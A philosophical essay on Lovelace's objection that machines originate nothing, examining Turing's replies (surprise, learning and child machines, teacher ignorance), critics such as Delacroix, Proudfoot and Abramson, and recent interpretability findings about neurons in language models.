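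The hardest case for this view is move 37, which DeepMind's programme AlphaGo played in a 2016 match of the board game Go. No expert had anticipated the move's value, and it forced experts to reconsider their understanding of the game. Delacroix accepts that the surprise was deep but denies that AlphaGo originated anything. Delacroix credits the Go experts instead, because they saw that the move called their shared assumptions into question when they could have dismissed it as just another new move.

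This is very close to the objection Turing expected from his critic, and his answer still meets it. If a human champion had played move 37, the other experts would have needed just as much insight to appreciate it, and we would still have credited the champion with it. Delacroix can reply that a champion might have been trying to challenge how others understood the game, while AlphaGo was not. But that difference concerns the player's autonomy, and it would hold even if the move had surprised nobody.

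The distinction between trivial and deep surprises is also less clear than it looks. A player who could calculate every line of play would have seen the value of move 37 in advance, so this surprise too came from our limited ability to process data. It was deep because it changed how people understood Go. Machines can surprise us deeply in that sense, so restating the "surprise" version of the objection in terms of wonder does not make it stronger.

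### Surprise as part of the concept

Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*, gives the observer's reaction a larger role. In the last section of his 1948 report, titled "Intelligence as an emotional concept", Turing writes that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, we have little temptation to imagine intelligence. One person may therefore consider a machine intelligent while another, who has found out its rules, does not.

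Proudfoot takes this to mean that intelligence is response-dependent, as some philosophers think colour is. On a simple theory of colour of this kind, a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. Similarly, a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an imitation game with no restriction on the subject. This is only a sufficient condition, so a computer that fails might still be intelligent. "Emotional" could simply be a warning about prejudice, but Proudfoot's reading explains why Turing tests whether the interrogator is fooled instead of just giving the machine a set of problems.

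Proudfoot thinks that Turing treats origination in the same way, and asks whether he merely changes the subject when he replaces it with surprise. Proudfoot says Turing acknowledged that his surprise at the hurried calculations had no philosophical consequence. In fact he admits only that he was careless, and he still counts those surprises. On Proudfoot's account, surprise matters when the person surprised is teaching a machine to generalise from experience. The machine is the ultimate origin of its actions if it then appears so to average educators. The main evidence is Turing's 1951 broadcast, in which he said that if a programme led a machine to do something interesting that we had not anticipated, he would be "inclined to say that the machine had originated something".

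This is a better argument than the one Turing gave in 1950. It excludes books, because nobody teaches a book to generalise, and it excludes the voltages for the same reason. Its weakness is that the answer depends on who is judging. A physicist who knows how light works still sees a tomato as red, but on Turing's account a person who finds out a machine's rules may stop regarding it as intelligent. Turing also wanted to keep the machine's teacher from knowing its inner workings in detail. Lovelace's objection is most persuasive to people who know how the machine works, and they won't be persuaded by a definition that relies on the judgement of people who don't.

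It is also doubtful that origination depends on anyone's response. Suppose a pupil amazes a teacher with a proof, and the teacher later finds the same proof in a library book the pupil had borrowed. The teacher will conclude that the first judgement was mistaken, not that the pupil had originated the proof until the book was found. Proudfoot could require educators to rule out copying before they judge, but this would make their judgements more reliable only because they had checked where the proof came from.

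## Turing's answer from learning machines

Turing returns to Lovelace in the last section of his paper. He admits that he has "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views, which is why he took such pains over the fallacies in opposing ones. He then describes how to build a machine that learns. His reply to Lovelace here is stronger than the one he gave under her name, because he questions whether the people who instruct a machine know what they are telling it to do.

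### Ideas in an atomic pile

A critic could say that a person "injects" an idea into a machine, which responds for a while and then goes quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing also compares the idea to a neutron entering an atomic pile, an early name for a nuclear reactor. In a small pile, the neutron causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a pile above a critical size, the disturbance will very likely grow until it destroys the pile. Turing thinks most human minds are "sub-critical", meaning that an idea presented to them prompts on average less than one idea in reply. A smallish proportion respond with a whole theory, and he asks whether a machine could do the same.

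Turing gives no figures, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose each idea prompts $k$ others on average. One injected idea leads to $k$ ideas, those lead to $k^2$, and so on. If $k$ is below 1, the expected total, counting the first idea, is

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

This comes to 2 when $k=0.5$ and 10 when $k=0.9$. When $k$ is 1 or more, the expected total is infinite, but a particular chain may still die out. If each idea has a 60 per cent chance of prompting two others and otherwise prompts none, $k$ is 1.2, and two chains in three die out.

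The person who injects the idea supplies half of the total when $k=0.5$ and a tenth when $k=0.9$. In a super-critical machine that share could become negligible, and it would then be misleading to say the machine had only done what we told it to do.

Turing's analogy is hard to apply because it is unclear what to count. Each result in Lovelace's Bernoulli programme leads to another without end, but she did not think the Engine was originating anything. The analogy helps only if we count the machine's own ideas rather than its outputs, and whether it has any is the question at issue. Turing says that the analogy and the passage after it are not convincing arguments but "recitations tending to produce belief".

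Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, sees a modern counterpart to Turing's atomic pile in language models, some of whose abilities appear suddenly when the model reaches a certain size. He adds that this typically happens where the measure is brittle, as in addition, where an answer is either right or wrong. Suppose a model's chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50 to 90 to 99 per cent. Its chance of getting all six digits of a sum right then rises from under 2 per cent to 53 to 94, so the score jumps even though the model has improved steadily. Turing's comparison also concerns how much one idea sets off, rather than which abilities come with size. A machine that takes one open problem and returns a proof with its own intermediate results, as some did in 2026, is a closer match.

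### The child machine

Turing wrote about a thousand digits of programme a day. At that rate, filling the $10^9$ digits of storage he thought the imitation game might need would take him a million days. He estimated that sixty people could do the work in fifty years, which is about right if they work every day. Since this also assumed that none of their work would be discarded, he concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable".

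Turing proposes to write a programme that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. He hopes that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets", so that something similar would be easy to program. Teaching it might take about as much work as teaching a human child. The first child machine is unlikely to be good, so the experimenter teaches one, sees how well it learns, and tries another. Turing compares this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expects it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will help.

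Part of the teaching uses rewards and punishments. A punishment signal makes the machine less likely to repeat whatever happened shortly before it, and a reward signal makes repetition more likely. Neither requires the machine to feel anything. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

If the teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil gets at most one bit of information from each reward or punishment. Turing remarks that a child who learned the poem "Casabianca" through yes-or-no guesses, with a blow for every "no", would feel very sore. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one item from about a million, but finding a thousand random letters would take about 4,700 answers.

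He therefore wants a separate channel for language. In one version the machine has a system of logic built in. The teacher says "Do your homework now", and the machine stores the fact that the teacher said so. It combines this with another stored statement, that everything the teacher says is true, and starts the homework. Other instructions govern which logical step it tries next, and Turing says these choices make the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner". The teacher may supply some of these instructions, but the machine may produce others from its own experience. It would then be doing more than obeying, since it would be using methods that nobody had given it.

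### How fixed rules produce changing ones

Turing expects some readers to find a learning machine paradoxical, because a machine's rules of operation should describe how it will react whatever happens to it, and so should never change. He agrees that these rules stay fixed, but says that learning changes other, less pretentious rules with only "ephemeral validity". He suggests a parallel with the Constitution of the United States.

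A machine with two possible answers, A and B, shows how this works. It keeps a score for each and always gives the answer with the higher score. A reward adds one to the score of the answer it just gave, and a punishment subtracts one. If A starts at 1 and B at 0, the machine answers A. After two punishments, A's score is −1, and the machine answers B. Its rule has changed from "answer A" to "answer B", but the rule for changing the scores has stayed the same. Neural networks learn in broadly this way, with a fixed procedure that adjusts billions of numbers.

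It's obvious who is responsible for the change in the small machine, because the teacher wanted B, but it may not be obvious in a large one. Turing expects a large machine's teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of its inner workings, even if he can roughly predict what it will do, whereas in ordinary computation we try to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing says the view that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do (the version with the added "only") "appears strange in face of this".

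This answers that version of the objection directly, because a teacher who doesn't know which rules the machine has arrived at can't have known how to order it to follow them. But such ignorance is common, since Turing says that most of the programmes we could put into a machine would make it do something that we can't make sense of or that looks completely random. He thinks intelligent behaviour departs only slightly from the discipline of computation. A learning machine is a better candidate for originating something than a random programme because the teaching selects for behaviour that is worth having.

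### Orders and their consequences

Turing had been working towards this reply for several years. Around 19 November 1946, less than two weeks after Hartree's letter to *The Times*, he wrote to the psychiatrist Ross Ashby about the brain "changing its neuron circuits" (quoted by Gonçalves). Three months later he spoke to the London Mathematical Society (typescript catalogued as *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*). The University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* lists the talk as the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence. In it, Turing imagined a machine that could change its own instructions beyond recognition and still do worthwhile calculations. He compared such a machine to a pupil, as he would again in 1948.

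Turing stated this answer most fully in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. He granted that Lovelace's remark described very well how people were using computers. A mathematician planned the whole calculation in advance, as if it were a military operation, and the less doubt there was about the outcome the better. Turing thought it fair to say that a machine used this way originated nothing, but he believed people could also use computers in ways that the remark did not describe.

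Turing also grants that a machine can do only what we order it to do, since anything else would be a mechanical fault, but he denies that we must know what the consequences of our orders will be. A person can plant a seed without understanding germination, and it will still grow. This is why, in the remark that Proudfoot relies on, he would credit a machine with originating something interesting that we had not anticipated, rather than say that the originality "lies entirely with us".

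The seed is a good example of starting a process without understanding it, but a gardener doesn't design the seed, whereas a programmer writes the programme. The comparison suits a learning machine better than an ordinary one, because its programmer writes only the procedure for learning. Because of the word "entirely", Turing can give the machine some of the credit and leave the rest with the people who built and taught it, which is easier to defend than giving the machine all of it.

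### A labour-saving method or an answer to Lovelace?

Turing's calculation about sixty workers suggests that he wanted machines to learn because programming them by hand would take too long. Abramson (2008), in *Turing's Responses to Two Objections*, argues instead that learning machines matter to Turing as an answer to Lovelace. Abramson (2011), in *Descartes' influence on Turing*, cites the philosopher Donald Davidson for the labour-saving reading and says it relies on isolated comments.

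Gonçalves also thinks that learning is Turing's real answer, and that a preprogrammed machine would be irrelevant to the imitation game. His best evidence is a lecture Turing gave in Manchester in about 1951. Turing said that a sufficiently elaborate machine could do well on any range of tests, but people would see through it because it kept repeating one kind of error and could not correct itself. He thought a machine that learned by experience would be much more impressive. He warned, though, that a teacher could arrange the machine's experiences so that it automatically took on "a previously intended form". Turing called this cheating, and thought it nearly as bad as hiding a person in the machine.

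The two readings are compatible, and Turing's text supports both. He begins the section with Lovelace and returns to her after describing the teacher's ignorance, so learning can't be only a way to save labour. But Gonçalves goes too far in excluding preprogrammed machines. Turing says his sixty workers "might accomplish the job", and the job was to programme a machine to play the imitation game. Earlier in the paper he says he wishes to allow machines whose makers can't satisfactorily describe how they work, but he doesn't say he requires them.

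### Abramson's epistemic-limitation condition

Abramson thinks Turing did require something of this kind. According to his epistemic-limitation condition, a computer thinks only if its behaviour is unpredictable even to someone who has access to its programme. The Manchester programme would not meet this condition, because its behaviour was unpredictable only as long as the programme was kept hidden.

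Abramson uses an example to explain why the stricter version is needed. A composer writes some symphonies, devises a clever algorithm that reproduces them, and dies without telling anyone how it works. Nobody can predict what a computer running the algorithm will play, but the computer obviously hasn't originated the symphonies.

His evidence includes the passage on the teacher's ignorance, the warning about cheating and the broadcast of May 1951. He also cites a 1952 radio discussion in which Turing said that once we see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, we regard the process as "unimaginative donkey-work". Turing said one might therefore be tempted to define thinking as "those mental processes that we don't understand". If this is right, making a thinking machine means making one that does interesting things without our really understanding how.

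This is weaker evidence than Abramson suggests, because Turing says only that one "might be tempted" by the definition, and draws his conclusion only "if this is right". He could equally be describing a bias. Gonçalves takes a similar passage from 1948 as a sign that Turing expected experts to explain intelligence away. This resembles what people now call the AI effect, the habit of deciding, once a machine can do a task, that the task never needed intelligence. If Turing thought that understanding a machine prejudices us against it, he had a reason not to make our lack of understanding a condition of thought.

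It may seem impossible for someone who has the whole programme not to know what it will do. Abramson's short answer is that Turing proved in 1936 that there will always be computers like this, assuming that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. In the form usually taught today, the proof runs as follows:

1. Suppose a programme $H$ could tell, for every programme and every input, whether the programme would ever stop.
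2. We could then write a programme $D$ that reads the text of any programme $P$ and uses $H$ to find out whether $P$ would stop on reading its own text. If $P$ would stop, $D$ runs for ever. If $P$ would run for ever, $D$ stops.
3. When $D$ reads its own text, it stops if and only if it doesn't stop. This is a contradiction, so $H$ can't exist.

The proof needs machines with unlimited storage. On 11 June 1951, less than a month after the broadcast, Turing wrote to the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley that the motions of any finite computer are "ultimately periodic" (Gonçalves prints the letter). A machine with $N$ states and no fresh input must, within $N$ steps, either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. We can therefore find out whether it will ever stop by running it until one of these happens. For the Manchester computer, with about $10^{50,000}$ states,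 this could take longer than anyone could wait, but the theorem of 1936 does not rule it out.

A learning machine receives fresh input from its teacher, so it needn't fall into a cycle, but the appeal to Turing's 1936 paper still fails. Turing says in the 1950 paper that all the future states of a discrete-state machine can always be predicted from its initial state and input signals. Even if a machine had unlimited storage, anyone could find out what it would say in a five-minute conversation by running a copy on the same questions. If thinking required unpredictability in principle, no digital computer could think, and Turing didn't believe that.

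Abramson's condition would be better if it were about understanding instead of prediction. He points out that a complete record of a computer's internal state often doesn't give a programmer a clear picture of what the programme is doing, which is why bugs are so hard to find. Someone could run a copy of the machine and correctly predict its answer without understanding how the machine reached it. This version of the condition fits Turing's remarks about the teacher and doesn't need the 1936 theorem. But mathematics would no longer guarantee the limit, and research could remove it.

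### Does learning give a machine enough autonomy?

Delacroix accepts that learning gives machines a kind of independence but denies that it is the kind needed to meet Lovelace's objection. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021), Delacroix says that AlphaGo's move 37 came from operational autonomy, which a pupil who has mastered long division also has. AlphaGo had learned to work within the game without help, and it had some $10^{170}$ possibilities to search. Creative autonomy is the ability to question and change the rules or conventions. To originate something, on this view, one must interpret what other people expect and challenge it in a way they can still understand. Delacroix calls the interpretive ability hermeneutic autonomy.

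This is a good objection to the idea that any machine that learns must be able to originate things. The small machine that switched from A to B learned something, but nobody would call it creative. Still, the condition is too strict as a general account of originating. A mathematician can originate a proof that uses accepted methods and confirms what everyone believed, without challenging anyone's expectations. Move 37 departed from a convention, though not from the rules of Go. Delacroix can reply that AlphaGo didn't recognise the convention as one, which seems right.

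Delacroix wrote in 2018 that people also develop their norms from earlier ones, so having learned from others isn't the obstacle. The objection is also harder to apply to language models than to AlphaGo, which dealt only with positions on a board. Language models learn from a vast record of what people say and expect, and can both follow a convention and discuss it. Whether this amounts to interpretation in Delacroix's sense is open to dispute.

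### If the teacher could look inside

For a long time, Turing's description of the ignorant teacher fitted the makers of neural networks well. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside these networks, found that a single neuron (a unit that computes one number) often seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

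Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that most neurons can be understood. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and found that roughly 90 per cent had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related ones, and about 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, even on its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figures depend on what counts as a single job.

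Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

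These findings make the teacher less ignorant, but they don't yet explain how a model finds a proof. The number of neurons involved also grows with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to understand such mechanisms fully, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that it has shifted substantially towards work that can help with safety sooner.

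If researchers explained a model completely, it would no longer count as thinking under the version of Abramson's condition that concerns understanding. It would also fail the Lovelace Test if its designer could give the explanation. This is hard to accept, because the model itself would not have changed and would still give the same proofs as before.

Turing's criterion in the 1951 broadcast doesn't have this consequence. It depends on whether the machine's programmers anticipated the result, and a later explanation can't change what they anticipated. Historians can trace part of Darwin's theory to his reading of Malthus, but we still say that Darwin originated the theory.

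Turing's other analogy in the 1950 paper, the skin of an onion, supports the same answer. When we explain an operation of the mind in purely mechanical terms, we say that it isn't the real mind and strip it off like a skin, only to find another skin beneath it. Turing concludes that if we eventually reach a skin with nothing inside, the whole mind is mechanical, though it is still a mind.

A model would still not deserve credit for originating a proof if researchers found that it had copied a published proof it had stored, or that its developers had arranged the training so that it would produce a proof they already had. The second case is the cheating that Turing warned about in Manchester. A teacher who could see inside the machine could rule it out more easily.
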